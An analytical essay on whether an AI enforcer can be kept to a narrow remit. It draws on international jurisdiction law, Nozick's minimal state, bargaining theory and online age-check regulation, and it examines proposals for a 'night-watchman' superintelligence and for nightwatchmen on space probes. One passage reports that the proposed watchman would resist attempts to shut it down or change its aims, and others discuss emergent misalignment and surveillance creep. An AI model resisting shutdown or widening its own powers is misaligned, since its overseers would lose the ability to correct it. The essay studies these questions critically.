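# Can an AI that enforces rules in one domain be kept from shaping behaviour outside it?

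## What an enforcer's jurisdiction is, and how its rules can reach past it

In September 2026 Discord, a San Francisco chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, began sorting its users worldwide into age groups and barring anyone it could not classify as an adult from age-restricted spaces. Its chief technology officer had written in February, in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, that British and Australian law was shaping how the checks worked. When the company first announced the plan, Gizmodo's *Discord Will Now Treat Everyone Like a Teen* noted that it also covered people in countries that do not require such checks.

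Every enforcer, whether a regulator, a referee or a piece of software, has a remit, which is the acts, people and places it has authority over. What it does inside the remit can change how people behave outside it, and any such change is a spillover. Countries have long had to live with spillovers from one another's laws, and lawyers have a developed vocabulary for them. The subject has come up again in artificial intelligence because software already enforces many rules, and because some researchers propose giving a far more capable system a short list of rules to enforce over the whole world while leaving everything else alone. People disagree about whether an enforcer that powerful could do so.

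### Prescribing, adjudicating and enforcing

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers, set out in the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014). Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for particular people or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to bring people or things before a court. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience or punish disobedience, such as by arresting someone or seizing the money in a bank account.

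A country can claim jurisdiction to prescribe on any of five grounds: the conduct takes place on its territory or has effects there; the person acting is its national; the victim is its national; the conduct threatens its security or another vital interest, as forging its currency does; or the conduct is one of a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, that concern every country. The effects ground matters most online, since a website run from one country can have effects in all of them. The American Law Institute's current restatement of the law, reproduced on the casebook site H2O, requires the effect to be "substantial". Applying a country's law to people or conduct outside its territory is called extraterritoriality. International law does not forbid it in general, and Ryngaert, in *Research handbook on extraterritoriality in international law*, cites the *Lotus* judgment of 1927 for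 this. Several countries can therefore have valid claims to regulate the same act.

Enforcement is much more closely tied to territory. One country's police may not investigate or arrest people in another without its consent, and doing so infringes that country's sovereignty. An American court cannot seize property abroad to satisfy its own judgment, even if the United States had the right to make the rule and the court had the right to hear the case. The American Society of International Law points out that the United States may, however, enforce a foreign judgment against assets on American soil, even where it could never have made rules for the parties itself. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes stated the territorial limit in 1911, when he wrote that a state may punish someone who causes harm from outside "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

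Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine companies that it cannot easily make pay. Griffiths (2026), who runs its online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had levied 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, for a total of more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the money. Ofcom can get a judgment and send in bailiffs if a company has British assets, but otherwise it has to find people and property abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the judgment. American courts generally will not do so if the judgment offends the US Constitution, as Byrne (2026), who represents the message board 4chan, stresses in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. The collection rate probably makes Ofcom look weaker than it is, because it began with small, risky services, nearly all of them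 overseas, and Griffiths expects large firms to be more likely to pay.

Rules can change what providers do even when fines go unpaid. Griffiths mentions services that are no longer in breach because they geoblocked Britain, restricting access for users who appear to be there. Others took their sites down. A geoblock confines the rule's effect to Britain but shuts British users out, whereas a takedown removes the site for everyone worldwide. Either way the provider obeys the regulator, and it chooses which method to use.

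### What "inevitable spillover" can mean

Someone who calls spillover inevitable may mean only that enforcement always has some effect outside the remit. That claim is nearly trivial, and legal scholars on both sides of the best-known dispute over internet jurisdiction accepted it but disagreed about what it implied. Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, imagined an American online bookseller whose books break English and Singaporean rules. Those rules would change what the bookseller does in the United States and what customers in third countries can buy. The sceptics Goldsmith was answering thought this illegitimate, and also unfair to a seller that could not know where its customers were. Goldsmith replied that they were relying on a nineteenth-century idea of territory that the law had since abandoned. Goldsmith (2000), in *Unilateral Regulation of the Internet*, treated spillovers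 as a real problem, and a more serious one than the threat of many countries regulating the same transaction. He thought spillovers might justify harmonising national rules, though the prospects for that were generally dim, but did not make a country's regulation illegitimate. Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, named the opposing position "Unexceptionalism" and used the same bookseller to argue against it.

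A stronger claim is that the outside effect is large and systematic, meaning that it affects many people in a predictable direction. Whether it counts as large depends on how it is measured. Discord said in February that outside the countries with age-check laws, more than 90 per cent of people would never see a prompt to verify their age. But a tenth of Discord's whole user base would be some 20 million people, and the company's software now assigns an age group to the other nine tenths as well, without asking them.

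The claim can also mean that outsiders come to follow the enforced rule itself, which is norm spillover. Discord is a mixed case. When its technology chief wrote in February, the laws in Britain, Australia and Brazil did not yet let the company rely on its own estimate of a user's age, so adults there who wanted age-restricted material had to verify their age through an outside vendor. Everywhere else, the estimate would usually be enough. Discord therefore adopted the purpose of the British rule in other countries, which is to keep minors away from adult material, without adopting the stricter British method.

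How much a rule changes things outside its jurisdiction can be unrelated to whether outsiders adopt it. A regulator that drives an industry offshore has a large effect on the places where the industry lands, though nobody there has adopted its rule. When a few foreign firms copy a rule because they like it, they have adopted it, but the effect is small. The serious dispute is over how big the effect is and whether outsiders adopt the rule. Calling the effect "inevitable" is a further claim, which one well-documented case of containment is enough to refute. Whether rules "usually" reach past their jurisdiction is harder to test, because it takes a comparison across many rules, including the ones that nobody wrote about because they changed nothing abroad.

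### How effects travel

Effects get past the edge of a remit by at least six routes.

- Firms standardise. In a press release of February 2026 Discord described its worldwide teen settings as building on the version it had launched in Britain and Australia the year before.
- Other states copy. Brazil's law on children's online safety took effect in March 2026, after the British and Australian ones, although the order of events does not prove that Brazil's legislators borrowed anything.
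- Conduct moves to where nobody enforces the rule, which is displacement. Some online providers, Griffiths reports, have incorporated in places whose company registers ask for little information, so that Ofcom will struggle to find them.
- Bargaining positions shift. If an enforcer abolished war, then countries negotiating over something quite different, such as who may claim resources in space, would no longer have war as their last resort, and the terms they could get would change.
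- People learn a norm and keep to it where nobody is checking, like a driver who fastens the seat belt out of habit in a country that does not require one.
- Someone builds the rule into a product, and the product travels. A language model trained to respect one country's speech law may answer in the same way in every country where people use it.

When the rules come from the European Union, the spread by way of firms or of imitating legislatures has a name, the Brussels effect.

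Firms also pass rules to one another by contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines what the EU's law on artificial intelligence means for banks and technology companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. If a European lender relies on a credit score generated by a company in Lagos, the Act may apply to that company directly. But even where the Act does not clearly apply to a supplier, a European customer can make much the same demands through a procurement questionnaire, audit clause or indemnity, and the supplier may lose the business if it has no evidence about its data and testing. Investors and financial supervisors may start asking for this evidence too. Because a contract clause does not carry over the whole Act, the supplier ends up following only part of it. Okoro and Radeljić reasoned from legal texts and business scenarios, which is enough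 to show that these channels exist, but not how many African firms have changed anything because of them.

Naming a route is easier than proving that a particular change came by it. Discord has its own reasons for checking ages, including a marked rise in the number of teenagers on the platform since the pandemic. In its September statement, Discord also said that it acted "rather than waiting to be told how to do it", and mentioned policymakers from the European Union to Indonesia who want stronger protection for teenagers. Some of what looks like the reach of British law is therefore a response to laws that other countries have not passed yet. Discord also hopes to influence those laws by having countries that legislate later use its system as their model.

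An enforcer can affect outside matters through bargaining without acting on them directly. A party's disagreement point is what it gets if a negotiation ends without a deal, and a party with a good one can hold out for more. In a reply to *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 post proposing a superhuman AI to keep the peace, a reader suggests that banning war would move the disagreement point for every other negotiation. The reader adds that a major power might oppose the whole scheme if it expected the new disagreement point to leave it worse off.

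### Which AI systems enforce rules

Automated moderation already works at great scale. In Discord's age system, a machine-learning model looks at signals such as how old an account is and which servers its owner has joined, and assigns an age group when its confidence is high. Other software then applies the consequences. For users in the teen group, Discord blurs images from friends that its filters flag as sensitive, and blocks such images from strangers. Discord writes these rules and runs the only place where they apply. It enforces them by prevention, without having to collect fines or persuade a foreign court, so it barely faces the gap between prescribing and enforcing that troubles Ofcom.

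Language models that refuse or restrict requests also exist now. An assistant that declines to write malware applies its developer's policy to whoever asks, in any country. Its power is narrower than a moderator's in one respect, since it can only withhold its own help, and the person may get help elsewhere. How much this limits its power depends on how many independent alternatives there are. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects the AI agents that draft, interpret and enforce law to run on a handful of underlying models, in which case each model's values and quirks would pass into many agents that look unrelated.

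The night-watchman AI is only a proposal, named after the political philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which protects people from violence and theft and does nothing more. In the 2025 post, a superhuman system's central task would be to prevent wars, catastrophes such as large-scale bioterrorism, and threats to its own ability to prevent them, including rival AIs. It would also stop premature claims to space, underhanded negotiating tactics such as extortion, and attempts to make a system of government permanent, such as using AI to keep an authoritarian regime in power. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), also a sketch, extends the idea to other star systems.

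Kolt describes government AI agents that could look for tax evasion or watch traffic cameras and issue citations, and says the account mixes current practice with speculation. Human agencies miss most small breaches because they lack the staff and attention to find them. Kolt argues that agents working at superhuman speed could bring about perfect enforcement, in which every breach of a rule is either prevented or detected and penalised. Nearly all the evidence on spillover comes from enforcers that fall far short of that standard, so extrapolating from it is risky, whichever conclusion one favours.

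### The competing views

Some people think a narrow remit can stay narrow if its designers specify it precisely and can guarantee that the system will enforce nothing else. Forethought calls that guarantee a crux and would probably oppose its own proposal without it. Others think any effective enforcer changes behaviour outside its remit, because everyone there plans around what it will do and what it has made impossible. A third group expects spillover to depend on conditions that people can discover and change, such as divisibility, which is how easily a firm or a system can behave differently in different jurisdictions.

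## The view that a narrow remit can be kept narrow

People who think a powerful enforcer can keep to a short list of duties are making a claim about the enforcer's own actions, so they can accept that others will react to it. The best-known version of the idea is about the state, and philosophers debated it long before anyone proposed giving the job to an AI.

### Nozick's minimal state

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that the only justified state is one "limited to the narrow functions of protection against force, theft, fraud", enforcing contracts, and so on. It may not force some citizens to help others, or ban activities to protect the people who do them. He derived these limits from individual rights, which he held that nobody may violate, even for a large benefit to society. On his view, a state that takes on further duties does wrong even if it performs them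 well.

Anarchists objected that even this state violates rights, because it has to suppress anyone else who tries to enforce justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* explains Nozick's answer. People without a state buy protection from competing agencies, and in each territory one agency comes to dominate. It then stops non-clients from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Because this leaves non-clients worse off, unable to enforce their own rights, the agency owes them compensation, most simply by protecting them too. The agency then becomes a minimal state, although nobody intended to create one.

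Nozick accepted that a narrow enforcer disadvantages people who never agreed to it, and thought it had to compensate them. Neither of the AI proposals named after the night watchman provides for compensation, although one would let major powers negotiate exceptions before they agreed to it.

Scholars disagree about how far the minimal state's powers extend. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may tax citizens to pay for police, courts and an army, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, it levies no taxes, even for protection.

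The last part of Nozick's book is the closest to the AI proposals. Nozick thought nobody knows enough to design the best society, so people should try many. Under a single enforcer, they could form communities of any kind, including socialist ones, and join or leave them as they chose. The enforcer's only job would be to stop communities from forcing their way of life on others. A community's own rules could be much stricter than the minimal state's, because its members had accepted them voluntarily.

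### A superhuman night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies the idea to relations between countries. Its author assumes that researchers have more or less solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. In the author's scenario, the world is still dangerous because the United States and China are racing to build the first artificial superintelligence (ASI). If many people can use powerful AI, a small group could commit large-scale bioterrorism. If only a few can, a country that is falling behind might start a nuclear war to avoid being at its rival's mercy. The author suggests making a night watchman the centrepiece of a treaty that ends the race.

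The watchman's main duty, preventing wars and catastrophes, would extend to genocide, but national police would still handle ordinary murders. If Russia were preparing to invade Poland, the watchman would tell it that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. To do this, it would have to observe the world as unobtrusively as possible. The author thinks armies would be easy to observe this way and bioterrorists somewhat harder.

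The watchman's other duties exist to protect the main one. It would deal with rival AIs by either stopping the training runs that might produce them or auditing the resulting systems. It would keep improving itself and raise the level of capability it considered safe, so that it didn't hold back everyone else's AI forever. It might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, unless they followed procedures its founders had laid down.

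The remaining duties are meant to keep the future open. The author imagines a treaty of 1700 in which the other powers gave England the whole Milky Way outside the Earth in exchange for Canada. Nobody today should feel bound by it, since the signatories did not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. For the same reason, if Singapore bought a claim to a large part of the reachable universe and sent probes to settle it, the watchman would stop the probes. The ban on making a system of government permanent also guards against arrangements that later generations cannot undo. The author's example of an underhanded negotiating tactic is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal.

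The major powers would first negotiate a written list of these duties. They might have to include exceptions that the author would regret, such as one allowing China to invade Taiwan. They would then need enough access to the system's training to check that its developers had used the agreed list and had not built in a back door. The author thinks a deal is possible because every power would be better off with almost any version than with none, much as the American states compromised over the slave trade and representation to form a union.

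No list can settle every case in advance, and the 2025 post suggests several ways to handle the rest. A panel of people, AIs, or people assisted by AIs could interpret the rules as courts interpret statutes. Or the watchman could be instructed to work out what a particular panel would agree on, or what would be a fair bargain between the world's powers, weighted by their power. The last option would let the strongest countries shape the remit every time a new question came up, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it fixed.

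Amending the duties or retiring the watchman would take a consensus of the major powers. The rules would not name those powers, because the United States and China may not matter in a hundred years, and a treaty that names them could preserve their influence long after that. Requiring consensus makes the remit hard to widen, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct by narrowing it, because a single major power that benefits from a mistake could veto the change.

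The author also considers dividing the work among several AIs. Separate systems could handle biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy, or an American and a Chinese watchman could oversee each other. The version that does most to keep the remit narrow has one system decide what action would keep the peace, a second check that the action is within the remit, and a third carry it out.

After writing the post, the author learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar scheme in 2022, under nearly the same name. Readers pointed to two similar ideas, the "security services" in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and the "Nanny AI", which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed as a way to hold off dangerous technology until people understood it better. One reader had independently come up with a "Guardian AI", inspired by Charles Stross's science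 fiction, in which a powerful AI intervenes in human affairs only to prevent the creation of other powerful self-improving AIs. The reader's version would probably also have to stop self-replicating weapons.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

The night watchman idea reappeared in a plan for settling space. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. A supplement to it mentions in passing that every probe sent to another star might have to carry a night watchman. Forethought developed the suggestion the following month.

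The argument starts from the distance between galaxies. If settlers conquered an inhabited galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and they might then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than punish anyone. Enforcement would therefore have to be local and prevent breaches instead of punishing them. Forethought worries about settlers who waste the resources of whole star systems in a race to grab more, or who create suffering on an enormous scale. A third worry is that somebody might trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Physics may not allow this, but Forethought cites an estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that people could trigger it deliberately.

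The nightwatchmen would enforce a universal code that requires respect for property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Each would have a decisive strategic advantage in its star system, so nobody there could successfully oppose it. To keep that advantage, it might have to monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself, except perhaps those too slow or primitive to be a threat. Otherwise the inhabitants could govern themselves however they wished. Forethought describes the scheme as a platform that could support many systems of government, a role much like that of the single enforcer over Nozick's communities.

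Forethought wants the code enforced with "100% reliability", which a footnote defines as an expected number of failures far below one across all civilisations and all of the future. If there are *N* star systems and each has a nightwatchman with a probability *p* of ever failing, the expected number of failures is *N* × *p*. Forethought speaks of billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems, so *N* is at least 10¹⁵ and *p* would have to be far below one in a quadrillion.

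The calculation gives the average number of failures, which is the same whether they happen separately or all at once. If every nightwatchman had the same design, a single bug would affect them all, and each would be too powerful for anyone in its system to stop. Using many designs would avoid this, but it would raise the chance that at least one was faulty, and one faulty design might be enough to let a rogue civilisation destroy its neighbours. Forethought accepts that this trade-off is unavoidable.

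Writing the code also involves a trade-off. A broad code that is hard to change could halt moral and social progress. Rogue actors could find ways around a minimal code, or alter it for their own purposes if it were easy to change. Forethought would therefore delay the first probes until people had thought carefully about the rules. A reader of Forethought's proposal doubted that thinking would be enough, and suggested increasing people's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and watching what went wrong at each step.

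Even a narrow code would require a lot of surveillance, possibly of every large industrial facility in a star system. Forethought would vary its intensity with the danger. A few people might get away with not paying a galactic tax, if there were one, but surveillance for vacuum decay would have to be close to perfect. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once settlers had reached every star system they could and the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to another. Forethought concedes that this would not protect people inside a galaxy whose rulers wanted them to suffer.

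The proposal depends on guaranteeing that a nightwatchman would enforce only the code, and Forethought calls this guarantee a crux. Forethought would not trust any present government with such powers, since technology for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. It expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems "with precisely specified remits", and points to work on structured transparency, which aims to let others use information only for one agreed purpose.

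Forethought mentions formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, as one reason to expect very high reliability. But the proof would not show that the specification was right, and somebody would still have to define "astronomical suffering" precisely enough for a machine to recognise it. Such a proof could rule out a nightwatchman that secretly hunts for dissidents, though it would not help much if people disagreed about whether a particular factory farm or computer simulation broke the code.

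### Why an AI might keep to its remit better than police do

A reader of the 2025 post compared the night watchman to the United States trying to be the world's policeman while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. The reader suggested that an AI might do this better because it could make more credible commitments, judge more impartially and refrain from abusing its powers, but then questioned each of these advantages.

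The reader argued that countries can already bind themselves very strongly, for instance by agreeing that the others will use nuclear weapons against whoever breaks a deal, but do not because they do not know what they want to commit to. This is a good point about treaties between countries, but a weaker one about an enforcer's remit. Threats of retaliation can hold countries to a deal, but give them no way to check what the enforcer intends to do with its power. If the major powers could inspect how developers trained the night watchman, they would know more about its intentions than they can ever know about one another's.

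A judge that nobody can bribe or frighten could apply vague rules that countries would not trust a human court with. But powerful countries could have found impartial human judges and have seldom deferred to them. The reader was also unsure whether even a perfectly aligned AI would be more impartial than the best of them. The most promising advantage seemed to be an AI's restraint in using its surveillance only for its intended purpose, though the reader suspected that humans could already have arranged something similar if they had wanted to.

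Another reader described how this restraint might work. Police enforce many laws, so most countries do not let them search homes without a specific reason. An inspector that enforced only a ban on self-replicating weapons, such as engineered viruses, could have much wider access, provided it never revealed anything else it saw. A human inspector cannot promise this, because people cannot choose to forget what they have seen. The operators of an AI inspector could erase its memory after each inspection, leaving only its report on the banned weapons.

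A third reader replied that people have good reason to distrust any government that says it is searching everywhere only to stop bioweapons. Even if that were true at first, the searches would set a precedent, and the government would be tempted to use them for something else. The reader allowed that an AI might be transparent enough to reduce this problem. Voluntary inspections would avoid it, and some people are working on a system in which biology laboratories inspect one another. But these would miss anyone who could make the weapon cheaply at home and did not want to be inspected.

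Erasure addresses only the danger that irrelevant information leaks out. It does not prevent whoever controls the inspector from giving it a longer list of things to look for. It may also make abuses harder to discover, because the erased memory is the best record of what the inspector looked at. The operators could keep a sealed log for auditors, but then the private information would still exist. They would have to choose how much risk of leaks and of undetected abuse to accept.

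### What "aggression" means

One reader of the 2025 post objected that nobody can define what the night watchman is supposed to prevent. Libertarians have long tried to build political systems on a ban on starting violence, but have struggled to settle whether trespassing or squatting counts. The reader asked what the watchman would do if China sent police officers to arrest people in Taiwan, or if a persecuted region tried to secede. The reader suspected that rules for international politics will always have loopholes, and that attempts to specify an AI's goals will fail for the same reason.

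Nozick's theory has the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defining aggression requires first saying what rights people have. Whether sending Chinese police to Taiwan is aggression or ordinary law enforcement depends on whether Taiwan has a right to govern itself. A watchman would be taking a side in that dispute whether it acted or stood by.

The best reply is that a rule can be narrow even if its edges are unclear. Most invasions are easy to recognise, and the post has the powers negotiate exceptions beforehand for the hard cases its author can foresee. It also lists genocide among the catastrophes the watchman would stop, which answers part of the reader's question about persecuted regions, though not whether they may secede. An interpretive panel would handle unforeseen cases. This reply is reasonable as long as hard cases are rare. If they are common,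 the panel will in effect decide how far the remit extends, and the written list will matter much less.

### A list that is already too long

Other readers thought the night watchman's duties went well beyond keeping the peace. One argued that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, since they use leverage to change what the other side does, and that no major country would give them up. This reader also doubted that anyone needed to police claims to space. Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered world between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, but they often renegotiated the terms, and other countries almost completely ignored the treaty. If England had acquired the Milky Way in 1700, nobody would take the claim seriously now.

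The argument about space leaves out self-replicating probes. Other countries could ignore the Treaty of Tordesillas because Spain and Portugal could not physically keep them out. A country whose probes reached most of the available stars first might be able to keep others out, and the 2025 post specifically calls for the watchman to stop such probes.

The ban on underhanded tactics is much harder to defend. It would require the watchman to judge the fairness of every important negotiation, and the author gives little guidance beyond one example of extortion. Dropping it would weaken the proposal only slightly. The inventor of the Guardian AI favours going further by limiting the remit to rival AIs and self-replicating weapons, because general peacekeeping raises many more disputes.

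Even people who like the idea tend to think of more things for the watchman to do. One sympathetic reader worried that a superintelligence could use propaganda to disrupt a rival country's culture. The watchman could prevent this too, but it would have to decide which kinds of influence were legitimate.

Forethought's universal code is shorter, but it includes property rights, and enforcing those also means taking a position on who owns what. *AI 2040*'s epilogue envisages permanent property rights in space, and *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that these would reflect how wealth happened to be distributed before human-level AI arrived. A nightwatchman that defended such rights would stay within its remit and still settle a major political question. Forethought also suggests some optional duties, such as enforcing contracts between star systems and perhaps collecting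 taxes for public goods, and Nozick's commentators disagree about the power to tax.

### Supreme and light-touch at once

One reader of the 2025 post found it hard to believe that a system could be "in charge of the world, but also really chill", and could not see how it would be light-touch in the ways that matter. Another thought a worldwide monopoly on violence was alarmingly close to worldwide authoritarianism. A third asked who would watch the night watchman.

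Defenders can reply that an enforcer's power is separate from how much it forbids. A system could be unbeatable and still forbid only a few acts that hardly anyone wants to commit. Both proposals are light-touch in this sense, but they require broad surveillance, because an enforcer that must never lose has to monitor anything that might one day defeat it, including every advanced AI project. This may be acceptable to people who mainly care about being free to act, but it may not be to those who care about privacy. Forethought grants that the scheme is incompatible with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy.

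The system's own values might also lead it to exceed its limits. One reader brought up emergent misalignment, the finding that training a language model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others. The reader inferred that good behaviour probably generalises too, so a well-aligned night watchman would have many values besides keeping the peace, and countries could not count on it to be politically neutral. The reader favoured splitting the job between systems that check one another. That would help if the systems had different values, but if their developers trained them all the same way, they might all overlook the same overreach.

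The reader who feared authoritarianism suggested giving several night watchmen separate territories and letting people move to whichever suited them. Some watchmen might be lax enough to let powerful AIs develop or probes escape, which the reader regarded as a useful safeguard against totalitarianism. Forethought, by contrast, wants a night watchman in every star system because a single lax territory might be enough to destroy all the others.

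## The view that any effective enforcer changes what lies outside its remit

People who think that even a strictly confined enforcer will change behaviour outside its remit have four main arguments. The oldest is about bargaining, and it was first made against a government much like the minimal state.

### Bargaining under enforceable rules

Half a century before Nozick's book, the economist Thomas Nixon Carver thought a government should prevent destruction and deception, enforce contracts, perform a limited list of other tasks such as running lighthouses, and otherwise let people deal with one another as they liked. The law professor Robert Hale, in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), replied that such a government decides far more than it seems to. A property right excludes everyone the owner has not admitted, including people who would use the thing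 peacefully, so a government that protects property does more than keep the peace. Someone who owns nothing may not eat the community's food, farm its land or use its machines unless an owner agrees. To eat, that person has to work for an owner, and the wage depends on how much trouble each side can cause the other by refusing to deal. No official sets the wage, but it would be different if the law had given the land and machines to other people.

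Hale called this pressure coercion, and used the same word for workers who get higher wages by threatening to quit. He did not mean it as blame. Even someone who finds this usage too broad to be helpful can accept his point that the terms people agree to depend on what happens if they fail to agree, and that the law decides much of what happens then. Hale also noticed that the effect crosses borders. How a government hands out rights to its natural resources can matter a great deal to people abroad, who have no representatives in that government and so get their own governments to put pressure on it. Hale thought disputes of this kind were the most likely source of modern wars.

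Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, applied similar reasoning to divorce. Courts probably had to settle a dispute in fewer than one divorce in ten. Couples worked out the rest themselves, but what a judge would have ordered still gave each parent "bargaining chips". Suppose the law would give the mother custody and a fixed share of the money, and the father two weekends a month with the children. Neither parent will accept a deal that is worse for them than going to court. But the father may offer money for more time, or the mother may find full custody a burden and pay him to take the children more often. The court's rule can therefore influence their agreement even if the agreement looks nothing like it.

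Couples also link matters that the law keeps apart. In most American states at the time, a father who owed child support could not defend himself in court by saying that the mother had stopped his visits. But lawsuits were slow and expensive, so a father could withhold support to get visits, and a mother could withhold visits to get support. An enforcer that deals only with war would find it just as hard to stop countries from negotiating over war and trade together.

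Mnookin and Kornhauser cite Nozick's night-watchman state when they describe the most permissive system they can imagine, in which couples could make almost any deal. Even there, a court would have to enforce the deal and impose a settlement on couples who could not reach one, so couples would still negotiate with that default settlement in mind.

The mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two countries can create a surplus of 100 by trading, and their disagreement points are *d*₁ and *d*₂. Nash's solution divides the surplus to maximise the product of each country's gain over its disagreement point. The first country then gets (100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2, which is its disagreement point plus half of what remains after both countries have received theirs.

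Suppose two countries are bargaining over a surplus of 100, and either can go to war if the talks fail. War would leave the stronger country with 40 and the weaker with 10. They split the other 50 equally, so the stronger country gets 65 and the weaker gets 35. Now suppose a night watchman makes war impossible, and each country could get 20 by trading with somebody else if the talks failed. They split the remaining 60 equally and end up with 50 each. The stronger country has lost 15 to the weaker one, although the watchman has no authority over trade and never gave an order about it.

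Only the difference between the disagreement points affects the shares. If peace had raised or lowered both points by the same amount, the countries would still have split the surplus 65 to 35. A ban on war therefore changes the terms most for countries of unequal military strength. It could also change the terms between a government and its citizens. If the watchman treated armed revolt as a breach of the peace, a government would have less to fear from citizens it refused to negotiate with.

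The reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* who raised the problem of disagreement points thought present property rights without war could reasonably be the new last resort on Earth, but could not see an equivalent for resources in space that nobody owns yet. Hale would have questioned the proposal for Earth too, since enforcing present property rights also decides who has the stronger position.

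How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Mnookin and Kornhauser admitted that no theory of bargaining allowed confident predictions of how a given rule would change the deals people made. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, based on interviews with a small number of recently divorced men and women, still calls this an open question and suggests that the answer depends partly on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they ask for information.

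Stevenson and Wolfers provide better evidence in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, which borrows the earlier article's title. They compared American states that had reformed their divorce laws at different times, and found a large fall in suicides among women after the reforms. They say that being able to leave without a spouse's consent could help by ending some abusive marriages and by giving the abused spouse more bargaining power in others, which might stop the abuse. Only the second is a bargaining effect, so bargaining cannot explain the whole decline. But such an effect would mean that a rule about ending marriages had changed how people behaved in marriages that continued.

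Defenders of a narrow remit can accept all this and reply that the trade example involves no norm spillover, because a ban on war implies nothing about how the two countries should trade. The old terms were not neutral either, since they reflected the threat of war. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that rules inevitably spread, but it does not make the effect any smaller. If every negotiation between a strong country and a weak one shifted by anything like 15 per cent of the surplus, that could easily be one of the watchman's most important effects.

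### Keeping clear of an uncertain line

People also give up lawful behaviour, which an enforcer has no authority to forbid, when they cannot tell exactly where the enforcer will draw the line. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty can lead people to over-comply, taking more care than the law requires to reduce their risk of punishment.

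Suppose a factory may pollute up to a legal limit, and each unit of pollution it emits, below or above the limit, saves it 1. An inspector fines it 100 if the measured pollution exceeds the limit. The measurements are right on average, with normally distributed errors. Exceeding the limit could save the factory at most another 50, so it has no reason to break the rule if the inspector enforces it accurately.

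If the factory stays *m* units below the limit, it gives up *m* and is still fined whenever the inspector's error is larger than *m*, so its expected cost is *m* + 100 × P(error > *m*). If the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the margin that minimises this cost is about 10.2 units. The factory then has a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful fine and an expected cost of about 12.3. With a standard deviation of 1, the best margin is about 2.7 units, the chance of a fine is 0.3 per cent and the expected cost is about 3.

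A more accurate enforcer therefore causes less spillover by this route, which is a strong reply if AI systems turn out to be better than people at detecting breaches. Accuracy also matters more than severity. Raising the fine tenfold, to 1,000, would widen the accurate inspector's margin only from 2.7 units to about 3.5, so people would not need to keep a wide margin even under heavy fines, as long as the enforcer was precise.

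*Probabilistic Compliance*, a law article on uncertain rules, similarly concludes that lower uncertainty tends to produce "more compliant positions and greater private gains". In the example, the factory with the better inspector is less likely to be fined and keeps more of its lawful savings.

Craswell and Calfee also found that great uncertainty can lead people to under-comply, because they may be punished whatever they do. With a standard deviation of 35, the factory would do best to exceed the limit and take the full gain of 50. It would lose about 42 on average, compared with 48 if it kept the best available margin. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, think that people who face more uncertainty may make only a slight adjustment, in either direction, and that they are hurt mainly by the greater chance that the regulator will disapprove of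 whatever they chose. This would explain why large companies lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable ones in exchange.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what causes the errors. Better instruments make an inspector's measurements more reliable, but they do not settle what counts as aggression or an underhanded negotiating tactic. If a country cannot predict how the night watchman will interpret those words, it has to keep a wide margin however well the watchman can see. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, argue that when a machine-learning model enforces a rule, the model's decisions become the rule people actually live under. Because such models are probabilistic, that rule is unstable. On social media, for example, experienced users test what a hate-speech detector will remove instead of relying on the written policy. People can do this when a mistake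 only gets a post deleted, but a country is unlikely to want to test which troop movements the watchman considers an invasion.

### How a remit grows

Bargaining and caution don't change the remit itself. But the remit may also expand, because an enforcer has to watch anything people could use to break its rules or threaten its power, as the night watchman would watch rival AIs from the start. The reader who invented the Guardian AI described another version, a "Guardian Council" of AIs and human overseers that the major powers would set up together. It would have to monitor its own founders constantly, since each would be tempted to evade it and try for a decisive lead. The reader doubted that this arrangement would be stable for long.

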